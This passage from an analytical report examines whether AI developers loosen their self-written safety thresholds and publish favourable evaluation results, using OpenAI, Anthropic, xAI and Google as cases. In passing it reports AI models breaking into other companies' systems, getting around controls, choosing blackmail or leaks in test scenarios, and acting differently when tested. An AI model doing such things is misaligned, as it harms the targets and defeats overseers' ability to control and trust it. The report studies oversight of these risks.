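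### Five predictions

None of the studies discussed so far measured slack in AI safety reports directly. A direct measurement would compare a published threshold or score with what the developer's staff privately expected when they wrote it. Without those private expectations, researchers have to look for the patterns that gaming would leave behind. If developers behave like the managers and banks in the earlier studies, these patterns should appear:

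1. Developers will choose easier or vaguer thresholds once a law makes them binding. Researchers can compare frameworks from before and after California's act took effect. Thresholds that stayed strict, even as a company's own models approached them, would count against the prediction. A looser threshold would not prove it, because the developer may have learned that its old test was a poor measure of danger.

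2. Developers will publish the results that suit them more reliably than the ones that don't. Some tests will drop out of system cards after a model does badly on them. It would count against this if developers kept the same tests from one model to the next, published the bad scores, and explained in advance why they were retiring a test.

3. Developers will ask for more than they need where asking is cheap. Their requests for electricity, for example, should exceed their later use by more when they can withdraw the request for free than when they have to pay regardless. An equal gap in both cases would count against the prediction. So does an admission in Anthropic's filing that it had earlier underestimated its need for computing power.

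4. Developers will slant their reports less than they could get away with. Internal documents could refute this in either direction, by showing that reports matched what staff believed or that the company routinely chose the most favourable version available. The evidence would have to come mainly from lawsuits, regulators' demands and whistleblowers. A partial slant could still be large, as it was among the students in Church and colleagues' 2019 experiment.

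5. Developers will slant results more where they expect less checking. Outsiders could test this by repeating some evaluations that the developer knew others would run and some that it thought nobody else could run. If the published scores were equally accurate for both, the prediction would fail. A larger gap on the second kind would support it, provided that those tests were not simply harder to run consistently.

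## Safety thresholds that developers write for themselves

If AI developers behave like managers, they will probably choose easier or vaguer safety thresholds once a law can punish them for breaking the ones they set. California's act took effect in January 2026, so there is now some evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a new document to satisfy the law and kept an older, voluntary one. OpenAI defines dangerous abilities about as strictly in its legal document as in its voluntary one, but in the legal document it promises much less about what it will do when a model has them.

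### From a dangerous ability to a safeguard

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published safety frameworks. To write and apply a threshold, each developer has to define the dangerous ability, choose a test, decide which score meets the threshold, and say what it will do when a model reaches it.

OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for cyber ability. A model reaches "High" if it removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from scaling up their operations. It reaches "Critical" if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

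OpenAI's staff use automated tests as proxies for these abilities and decide in advance which scores suggest that a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing a model that reaches the High threshold. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a higher standard.

| Step | What the developer decides | How it could add slack |
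|---|---|---|
| Ability | What counts as dangerous | Add conditions such as "many" or "hardened" |
| Test | Which tasks stand in for the ability | Choose tasks harder than real misuse, or give the model poor tools |
| Level | Which score counts | Set it high, or leave room to overrule it |
| Safeguard | What happens after a crossing | Promise only "appropriate" measures |

How strict a definition is also depends on what it compares the model with. OpenAI based its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons on how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, which is stricter than comparing it with the previous generation of models. Suppose each generation raises a novice's chance of success by 3 percentage points, and the threshold is a gain of 10 points. The fourth generation would cross the threshold when measured against 2021, but no model would ever cross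 it if each were measured against the previous generation.

OpenAI also commits to some strict testing practices, which are to test a version of the model that rarely refuses, use the best tools available, and treat the result as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities. But the scores only inform a "holistic judgment". An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject. The company can therefore treat a model as dangerous despite a low score, or as safe despite a high one.

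Developers can loosen a threshold a great deal without changing any test or limit, by changing how they combine its conditions. Suppose a model has a 70 percent chance of exceeding the limit on each of three independent tests. It has a 97 percent chance of crossing the threshold if one high score is enough, but only a 34 percent chance if all three scores must be high.

In February 2026, OpenAI and a watchdog group, the Midas Project, disagreed about a condition of this kind. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High for cyber ability. For such models, the Preparedness Framework lists safeguards against misalignment, meaning that the model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put these safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that it needed them only for a model that could also work independently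 for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It conceded that its wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026).

The framework puts the condition about independence in its description of the risk, not in its list of required safeguards. That favours the Midas Project's interpretation, although OpenAI could reasonably say that the safeguards exist to address that risk. Gallagher adds, in the Midas Project's overview *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, that OpenAI said it had no robust way to test for long-range independence. If nobody can test a condition reliably, the developer has a lot of discretion in deciding whether it has been met.

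A precise threshold is harder for a developer to get around. In August 2025, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, and said the threshold did not apply to coding models. A later xAI model scored 49 percent, just under the limit. One score just under a limit is weak evidence of gaming, but outsiders could compare these results with the limit only because xAI had published it. Other companies that saw this might decide not to publish a number.

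Developers can also avoid a threshold by deciding that a model needs no new tests. Google commits to testing again when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated a mode of Gemini 3, and the updated mode scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google first said its existing safety evaluations covered the update, then said it had run additional ones. It released a newer model, with its own report, a week later.

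### OpenAI's legal and voluntary frameworks

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet its duties under California's act and the EU's Code of Practice.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary, April 2025 | Written for legal duties, May 2026 |
| Size of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion, in one incident |
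| Categories | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Cyber, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, loss of control |
| Highest cyber level | Critical | Tier 3, in nearly the same words |
| Response at that level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No specific safeguard or halt |

The legal document is stricter in some ways. It applies to much smaller disasters and covers more kinds of risk, including *loss of control*, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. OpenAI also says in the document that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

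But some of the wider coverage is in name only. OpenAI defines no tiers for harmful manipulation, and it calls most of its loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". It also says much less about what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI promises "appropriate" safeguards and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, but it does not define those levels. California's attorney general could more easily prove that OpenAI had ignored a rule to halt development than that it had accepted too much risk.

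OpenAI left its most expensive promise, the halt rule, out of the document that California can enforce, as the prediction would lead us to expect. A less cynical explanation is that the two documents have different roles. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the legal document as a way of applying relevant parts of it. The law also influenced the format, and a safety framework template from METR (2025), drawn mainly from the EU code, has the same four risk categories. But neither the law nor the template prevented OpenAI from including its existing halt rule.

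In September 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI was not following even this document. The group said OpenAI had published no risk tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). None of the three system cards had a section for any of the four categories. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law and pointed to the evaluations it had published under the Preparedness Framework.

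In the legal document, OpenAI says that it reviews the tiers for each category, records the results in a model report, and publishes "details of these assessments" at launch. It never explicitly promises to publish a tier number, so it might argue that its cyber and biology ratings are enough detail. That argument is weakest for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no such category. OpenAI did publish some relevant evidence, including tests of whether Astra would break out of an assigned task, but readers cannot tell which tier OpenAI thought the model had reached.

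If the allegation is right, OpenAI's behaviour looks more like that of the companies that stopped mentioning their emissions targets than that of a manager negotiating an easy budget. Even a strictly defined tier can't embarrass the company if nobody publishes it.

### Anthropic's dropped promise

Anthropic became the first major developer to explain how it would comply with California's act on December 19, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It put its legal promises in a new document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one.

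Gallagher calls the legal document "significantly thinner" and says it defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards, much like OpenAI's. Anthropic says its document covers both the tiers and its approach to safeguards. Gallagher mentions only one document at Google, the Frontier Safety Framework, so the split may not exist at every developer.

Anthropic then rewrote the voluntary policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version, in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

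Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, replaced that commitment with a list of what every developer should do at each threshold and a list of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do.

Anthropic's recommendations for developers and its own plans differ most for models that could do the work of large research teams. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that even users backed by leading governments could not use or steal such a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, test its models' behaviour, and publish the results. It says it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations unilaterally.

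Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong protections, it will delay until its own protections match theirs. It has no fixed duty to stop in other cases.

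Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses influence. However, Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before rivals forced it to.

Gallagher also quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. His statement is unusually direct evidence that a developer feels the incentive that leads managers to distort their results.

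Jensen wanted to stop tying managers' pay to budget targets so that they could forecast honestly. The same reasoning supports Anthropic's rewrite of its safety policy, because a developer may report a dangerous ability more candidly if the report no longer triggers an automatic pause. Anthropic now promises to publish a risk report every three to six months and to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. The disadvantage is that a developer may honestly report a dangerous ability without pausing.

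Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, agreed with *Time* magazine that the change dropped a safety pledge. Gallagher argued that Anthropic had treated the law as an exercise in minimising its commitments. In December, Anthropic had praised California's act for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon such practices once models became more capable or competition intensified. Two months later it openly abandoned its own pause commitment, publishing the new policy, its reasons and a log of changes.

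The timing only partly fits the prediction. By February, Anthropic had written a separate document for the law, so California could not fine it just for breaking the voluntary policy. The threat of a penalty might explain why the legal document was thin, but it does not explain why Anthropic weakened the voluntary policy. The cost of a pause is a better explanation. In 2023, the promise to pause applied to models that nobody had built, but by 2026 it might have delayed products that Anthropic was about to sell. Developers may make their thresholds easier to meet when the thresholds start to cost them money, whether or not a law applies.

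Anthropic was also open about the difference between what it thought safety required and what it would promise. It acted more like a division head who tells headquarters to expect $10 million but commits to only $8 million than like a manager who hides slack. Headquarters may dislike the lower commitment, but it has the information it needs.

### Astra reaches the highest threshold

OpenAI's treatment of Astra is the best evidence against the prediction. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber ability. It had reached that conclusion only the night before. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

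On August 18, 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which models learn from rewards. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company described "great cost and delays" to its research and estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitored.

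OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it rated the model Critical, a rating it had never given before. It used the definition it had published in April 2025, before California's act existed. Although the rating required stronger safeguards, OpenAI did not rewrite the definition or argue that Astra had not broken into "many" hardened systems, as a developer looking for slack could have done.

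OpenAI had more freedom over what happened next, because it decided when the model had crossed the Critical threshold, what safeguards it needed, and whether they were good enough. The Preparedness Framework calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards for a Critical model. In August, OpenAI continued the Astra work that met its new controls, which it could justify because it had not yet rated the model Critical. When it did, it announced at the same time that the safeguards were sufficient. Two days later it released the model along with OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), less than four weeks after the first warning.

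That short delay limits what we can learn from the case. OpenAI prepared its safeguards within weeks, so admitting that its product had crossed the threshold meant spending time and computing power, but not giving up the product.

The rating may also have had commercial value. OpenAI sells cyber defence and considers it a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune (2026). A model that finds unknown flaws in well-protected systems is attractive to cyber defence customers, though this benefit was smaller at first because OpenAI restricted the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

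The pause was partly a response to the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so the threshold wasn't its only cause. Some critics thought OpenAI should have used the Critical rating earlier. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Fortune (2026) that one of the models in the July incident appeared to meet the definition already. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, its most capable released model at the time, only High. Whether the July attack qualified depends largely on whether Hugging Face was a "hardened" target, and people can honestly disagree about what counts as hardened.

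OpenAI also asked California for a stricter law. On August 21 it proposed that SB 53 cover models still in training or testing, require developers to monitor them for serious incidents such as breaking into another company's systems, and set stronger security requirements throughout development. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) notes that no rule had required OpenAI to disclose the Hugging Face break-in, which it revealed voluntarily.

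OpenAI had lobbied against the act a year earlier. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports one executive's view that smaller competitors might struggle to afford such safeguards. OpenAI had just paid for many of them itself. A company would ask for more regulation whether it sincerely wanted safer development or wanted to burden its competitors.

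Either way, OpenAI's request for more monitoring and security is evidence against a simple ratchet effect, because a manager who feared harder targets would not volunteer to make a costly new practice compulsory. But OpenAI did not ask California to write or approve the thresholds, so even if it got everything it requested, it could still decide for itself what counts as Critical.

### Other reasons to loosen a threshold

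Developers wrote their first thresholds when they knew little about the models they would later build, so some changes reflect what they have learned. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, because it had come to believe that the levels of this ability it had chosen were not dangerous enough to need them. In the same update, it added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

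A developer that is learning honestly should sometimes tighten its thresholds, as in that second change. If loosening and tightening were equally likely, five loosenings in a row would happen only about 3 percent of the time. But they may not be equally likely, because a cautious first guess is more likely to need loosening. The timing of a change would be more informative. Discovering that a test is misleading is a good reason for a change if the developer doesn't yet know how its next model will score, but outsiders have more reason for suspicion if it noticed the flaw only after a model had failed.

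Other early promises turned out to be impractical. Anthropic once required comprehensive tests after every three months of improvements to a model. It extended the interval to six months because the shorter one forced teams to prioritize frequent testing. A developer with a problem like this can name the obstacle and offer a substitute that takes similar effort. Anthropic's risk reports take effort, and it promises outside review of some of them. But they only partly replace the pause, which can prevent a danger rather than just inform people about it.

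Excuses based on rivals' behaviour are harder to judge, because a developer can always cite a competitor. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions make the excuse harder to use in secret.

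If competition is the real reason, developers should also become stricter when rivals do. Anthropic has promised this for its most capable models, so whether it delays or carries on when it is clearly ahead would be strong evidence of whether it is sincere. But Anthropic judges for itself whether it is ahead, using information about its unreleased models that outsiders lack.

A developer that feels trapped by competition should also want laws that bind everyone. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, including its penalties for companies that break their own frameworks. In June 2026 it proposed federal rules for frontier developers, adding that Congress should not override state laws with weaker ones. Both actions support its explanation only modestly, because backing a law is a much smaller sacrifice than pausing.

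Frequent policy revisions make all of these explanations harder to check. The change log in the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions in less than five months. At least one of the later changes tightened the policy by giving the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust power over outside reviews. Anyone who compared only the first and last versions could miss a threshold that was changed shortly before a release.

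Safety frameworks were already vague before California could fine anyone for breaking them, so the law cannot have caused all the vagueness in today's documents. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest, at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Researchers could apply the same criteria to each company's legal and voluntary documents, and to new frameworks from developers too small for the strictest duties. The law would be the likely cause if only the legal documents scored worse, but competition and the rising cost of safeguards would be better explanations if the voluntary ones had weakened just as much.

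## Safety results that developers measure and publish themselves

A strict threshold does little good if the developer compares it with a misleading score. Accountants can check a division head's profit against invoices and bank statements, but the records behind a safety score mostly stay inside the company. The score also depends on choices the developer makes before there is anything to check. If developers behave like managers, they will tend to make those choices in their own favour, especially where readers can't see them.

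### From test to published score

The developer starts by picking a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. If the benchmark is public, readers can judge the tasks, but the model may have seen the answers during training. A private benchmark avoids that problem, but readers can't inspect the tasks. In May 2025, Anthropic published the results of a private test of Claude Opus 4's knowledge of bioweapons. It gave no sample question, so readers couldn't tell whether the test asked for facts or for planning, as Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) point out in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* The test also had only 33 questions. A model that could answer 60 percent of all such questions would score between about 43 and 77 percent on 19 out of 20 tests of that length.

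The format of a test's questions can hide a model's progress. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its new o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59 percent on a virology test in which each question had one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran a harder format that required the model to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent against 35 for o1. SecureBio recommends the harder format but had not yet published it when OpenAI released its report. OpenAI also made a different biology test harder by removing the multiple-choice answers, and it explained that change clearly.

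The number of attempts can matter even more than the format. If a model has a 30 percent chance of completing a simulated break-in each time it tries, the developer could truthfully report a success rate of 30 percent for single attempts, or 83 percent for at least one success in five attempts. The higher figure is a better guide to what a criminal who can keep trying could do.

Developers seldom publish enough detail for anyone to repeat a test. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered public results for about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. In 96.5 percent of them, at least one basic setting was missing, such as the maximum length of the model's answers. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an outsider had published results. In these, the developers gave none of the basic settings, and the outsiders gave 17 percent of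 them on average. The gap is in the direction that gaming would predict, but much of the omission is probably a bad habit of the field, because the outsiders had no model to sell and still left out most of the settings.

HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, summarises each model's results by averaging its scores on five benchmarks, so a 20-point fall on one lowers the average by only 4 points. On three of the five, almost every model passes almost every item, according to Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*. Those three raise every model's average but do little to separate safer models from more dangerous ones.

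A scoring formula can mislead readers too. A benchmark called R-Judge asks a model to label 571 records of AI agents at work as safe or unsafe, and 52.7 percent of them are unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines the share of the model's "unsafe" verdicts that are right (*P*) with the share of the unsafe records that it catches (*R*):

F1 = 2 × *P* × *R* / (*P* + *R*).

A model that answers "unsafe" every time catches all the unsafe records, so its recall is 1. It is right 52.7 percent of the time, so its precision is 0.527 and its F1 score is 0.69. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that five of the 21 models it tested had lower F1 scores than this, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

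| The developer's choice | What readers can usually check | What they usually can't |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Its name, and the questions if they are public | Which other tests the developer tried |
| Conditions | The model version, and sometimes the format | Whether better prompts or tools would have raised the score |
| Attempts | The number, if the developer states it | Runs that the developer discarded |
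| Results | The published scores | The unpublished ones |
| Summary | The formula | The individual answers |

Outsiders can test a released model, and they often do so with public safety benchmarks. Ghosh and colleagues found that the developer was the only source of results for 0.8 percent of safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1 percent of benchmarks for AI agents. This is evidence against the comparison with managers, because outsiders rarely recalculate a division head's figures. However, the data came largely from public leaderboards and volunteers, so they probably include few of the private tests that developers use for weapons and other catastrophic risks.

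### What developers leave out

A developer can publish only accurate scores and still mislead readers by leaving out the tests on which its model did badly. The largest study of such gaps, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), covers social effects such as bias, privacy and energy use, not catastrophic risks. The researchers read 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most written by outsiders. They scored each report's detail in seven areas, from 0 for no test to 3 for a test described well enough to understand. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

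Part of that gap comes from the study's design. The researchers found outside studies by searching for each topic, so a paper on bias would cover bias in detail. A developer's report was scored on all seven areas and got zero for each one it skipped. The change over time is more revealing because it compares developers' reports with each other. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the eleven released in the third quarter of 2025. Meta already knew how to run bias tests, having reported them in detail for its first two Llama models, but it mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent one.

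Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people at companies and non-profits that develop models. One said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said companies report nothing on the environment because they don't want to look bad. An interviewee cited the political climate when discussing bias and said "it's something we downplay". Developers gave the most detail about offensive and other sensitive content, which worries the businesses that buy their models.

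Other interviewees gave more innocent explanations, including too few staff and a lack of good methods for measuring privacy or working conditions. Ten interviews can't show which reasons are most common. The study also can't distinguish developers that ran a test and hid the result from those that never ran it. A developer that expects a bad result may prefer not to run the test, because then there is no result for a whistleblower or a court to expose.

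McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts, some of them at AI companies, for *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard with 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks. Under the standard, a developer should disclose the number of questions, the exact model version, the active safeguards, the number of runs, a comparison with human experts and what result would have changed its conclusion. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, which then publicly vouches for it. The standard covers only reporting, so a developer could satisfy it with a thorough description of a bad test.

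Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three of the most detailed reports from spring 2025, which covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best-documented test met 11 of 23, and Google's met 5 of 19. Seven of the 23 criteria that Reed and colleagues compared across the reports were not met by any company, even partly. No company fully described how it had tried to get the best performance out of its model, or stated concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusion about the model's abilities.

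Some omissions made a model look less dangerous. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the rest. But unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google published margins of error for the virology test. Each company omitted something that a rival had published, so the omissions were avoidable, but they didn't consistently serve the companies' interests.

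Two of the three people who graded these reports had led the work on the standard, and the companies wrote the reports before the standard existed. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed. But the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates more broadly how much developers disclose about their models, fell from 58 to 40 over its last two releases, according to the 2026 AI Index as cited in *Frontier Lag* (2026). Developers may be saying more about a few dangerous abilities and less about everything else.

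Developers don't seem to document safety more thoroughly when more people use their models. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models that anyone can run on their own computers. About three-quarters had some safety-specific information, but this was often a general disclaimer that described no test. The number of downloads explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how much the documents covered safety and governance, while the developer's identity was a much better predictor. The researchers counted keywords, which is a crude measure, but their result suggests that developers follow their own habits more than their users' needs.

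### Picking the best of many scores

A developer that tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score will overstate the model's quality, even if it measures every version honestly. The clearest evidence concerns capability, not safety. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before it released Llama 4. Developers did not have to publish the scores of versions they decided not to release.

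Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and luck moves each score up or down by about 10 points. On average, the highest of the 27 scores will be about 20 points too high. Singh and colleagues tested this on a small scale by entering two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of the study in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said the two scores had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was only noise. That is true, but a developer that can choose between two noisy scores will choose the higher one. The size of the benefit is less certain. Singh and colleagues simulated gains of 50 to 100 points from testing 10 to 20 versions. LMArena replied that they had picked the spread of scores arbitrarily, and it put the gain at about 11 points after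 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Neither side is neutral, since several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta, and LMArena was defending its own product.

LMArena's best argument is that the error disappears as new visitors vote on the released model. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026) still let developers test several versions in private, but the leaderboard marks a score from these tests as preliminary until enough votes arrive after the release.

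A system card usually has no equivalent of those later votes. If a developer tested ten versions of a model for dangerous abilities, released the one with the lowest score and published that score, the score would understate the danger, and the error could last as long as the model was in use. The leaderboard study doesn't show that any developer has done this, and McCaslin and colleagues mention it only as a future possibility. A developer could easily remove the error by testing the chosen version again and publishing the new result.

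### What a score measures

Even if a developer publishes every score, its tests may measure the wrong thing. The *validity* of a test is how closely its score tracks the real-world risk it is meant to measure. A test can give the same score every time and still have low validity, just as a factory can count its minor accidents precisely and learn little about the chance of an explosion.

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues raised an influential doubt about the validity of safety benchmarks. They combined chat models' results on tests of knowledge and reasoning into one ability score, then calculated how closely various safety benchmarks followed it, with 100 percent being a perfect match. MT-Bench, a test of how well a model satisfies its users, had a correlation of 79 percent with ability, and Chatbot Arena had 62 percent. Tests of ability had an average correlation of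 67.5 percent with each other, so these two measures of "alignment" behaved much like further tests of ability. A developer could therefore raise the scores by building a larger model and advertise the result as progress on safety.

In more recent tests, the link between ability and safety scores depended on the benchmark and even on the scoring formula. Wang and colleagues tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. Models' knowledge scores had a correlation of 0.71 with their scores on R-Judge when the formula gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records. The correlation was 0.16 when the formula counted only the share of safe records a model identified correctly. In fictional scenarios that gave models a chance to blackmail someone or leak information, models with higher knowledge scores tended to behave worse.

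The benchmarks also ranked the same 18 models differently. Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm, which scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes. On R-Judge, it was the worst at recognising safe behaviour, labelling 96 percent of the harmless records unsafe. AgentHarm's formula doesn't include whether the model refused, so a model that tries to help a criminal and fails can score as well as one that refuses, even though the first may become more dangerous as it becomes more competent.

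A developer can choose which benchmark results to publish. If it ran several respectable benchmarks and published only the one on which its model ranked highest, readers might never know that the model ranked near the bottom on others. But not all benchmarks are arbitrary. Models that did well on AgentHarm also tended to resist a separate set of prompts designed to get around their safeguards, with a correlation of 0.72 after Wang and colleagues adjusted for knowledge. This agreement is expected because both tests measure whether a model helps with harmful requests.

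A benchmark can measure less than its name suggests. HarmBench tests whether models refuse harmful requests, and Stewart and colleagues used the results of 81 models to check whether it measures one tendency or several. A statistical model with separate factors for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text predicted the results much better than one with a single factor. A quarter of the prompts ask for copyrighted text, while one in seven concerns chemical or biological harm. A developer that trained its model to stop reproducing song lyrics and books could therefore raise the score by up to 25 points without making the model less likely to help with a weapon.

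*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 68 percent of the safety benchmarks it reviewed test a single exchange with the model, although people often use models over long conversations or as agents. It also reports that few benchmarks specify what real-world quantity a score stands for, so for most of them nobody can say how much more dangerous a model that scores 80 is than one that scores 60. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) summarises a separate review of 445 papers on AI benchmarks, which found that 27 percent of the benchmarks relied at least partly on whatever material was convenient to collect.

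### High scores and real laboratories

A test score can also exaggerate danger. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from mid-2025, beat human experts on several written tests of biology and chemistry. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that help from models of that generation made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

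Written tests leave out much of what a novice would find hard, such as handling samples and noticing that something has gone wrong. A model may be able to explain how to fix a failed experiment, but the novice has to describe the failure correctly first. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model would help a novice do real harm. A low score is better evidence of safety, provided the developer tried hard to get the model's best performance, because someone who depends on the model for information can't get far without correct answers.

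The models may have helped participants by an amount that the trial was too small to detect. If half the participants had help from a model, and half of the others succeeded without it, a trial of this size would be likely to detect only a gain of more than 20 percentage points. A smaller gain could still matter if thousands of people tried. The trial also gives little evidence about people who already have laboratory training, or about the much stronger models that developers have released since.

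A developer that reports a high biological risk based on written tests may be overstating the danger in good faith. If so, a regulator who demanded every score would be no better informed about the true risk. Models also increasingly recognise tests, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) warns that they may behave differently during tests, so a developer can misread its own results.

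### How a definition shapes an incident count

The number of incidents depends on what qualifies as one, so incidents are not necessarily firmer evidence than tests, even though they have already happened. When OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, the state of California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

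The act's wording suggests why. The break-in apparently hurt nobody, so it would probably have counted under the act only if a model had deceived OpenAI, and a model can get around a control without deceiving anyone.

A count of incidents reported under SB 53 would therefore leave out the break-in. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the act, thinks the state was wrong to settle for such a narrow law after Newsom vetoed his earlier bill.

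Anthropic could truthfully report its models' break-ins during cybersecurity tests as one incident, three or four, because they involved one configuration error, three companies (according to Merken and Scarcella) and four models. Under California's definition, it might not have to report any, since nobody appears to have been hurt.

A narrow definition is easier to apply and saves officials from reading thousands of reports about minor faults. But serious harm is rare, so a count limited to deaths and injuries may stay at zero for years while near misses become more common. Merken and Scarcella describe a proposed federal law that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers include records of observed misbehaviour in their reports on internal use. These records would give officials some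 warning without requiring them to treat every fault as an emergency.

A broader definition would also give developers a reason not to check their records. If Anthropic had not reviewed its own, its count would have been lower even though its models would have been just as dangerous.

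## Compute, electricity and money that developers say they need

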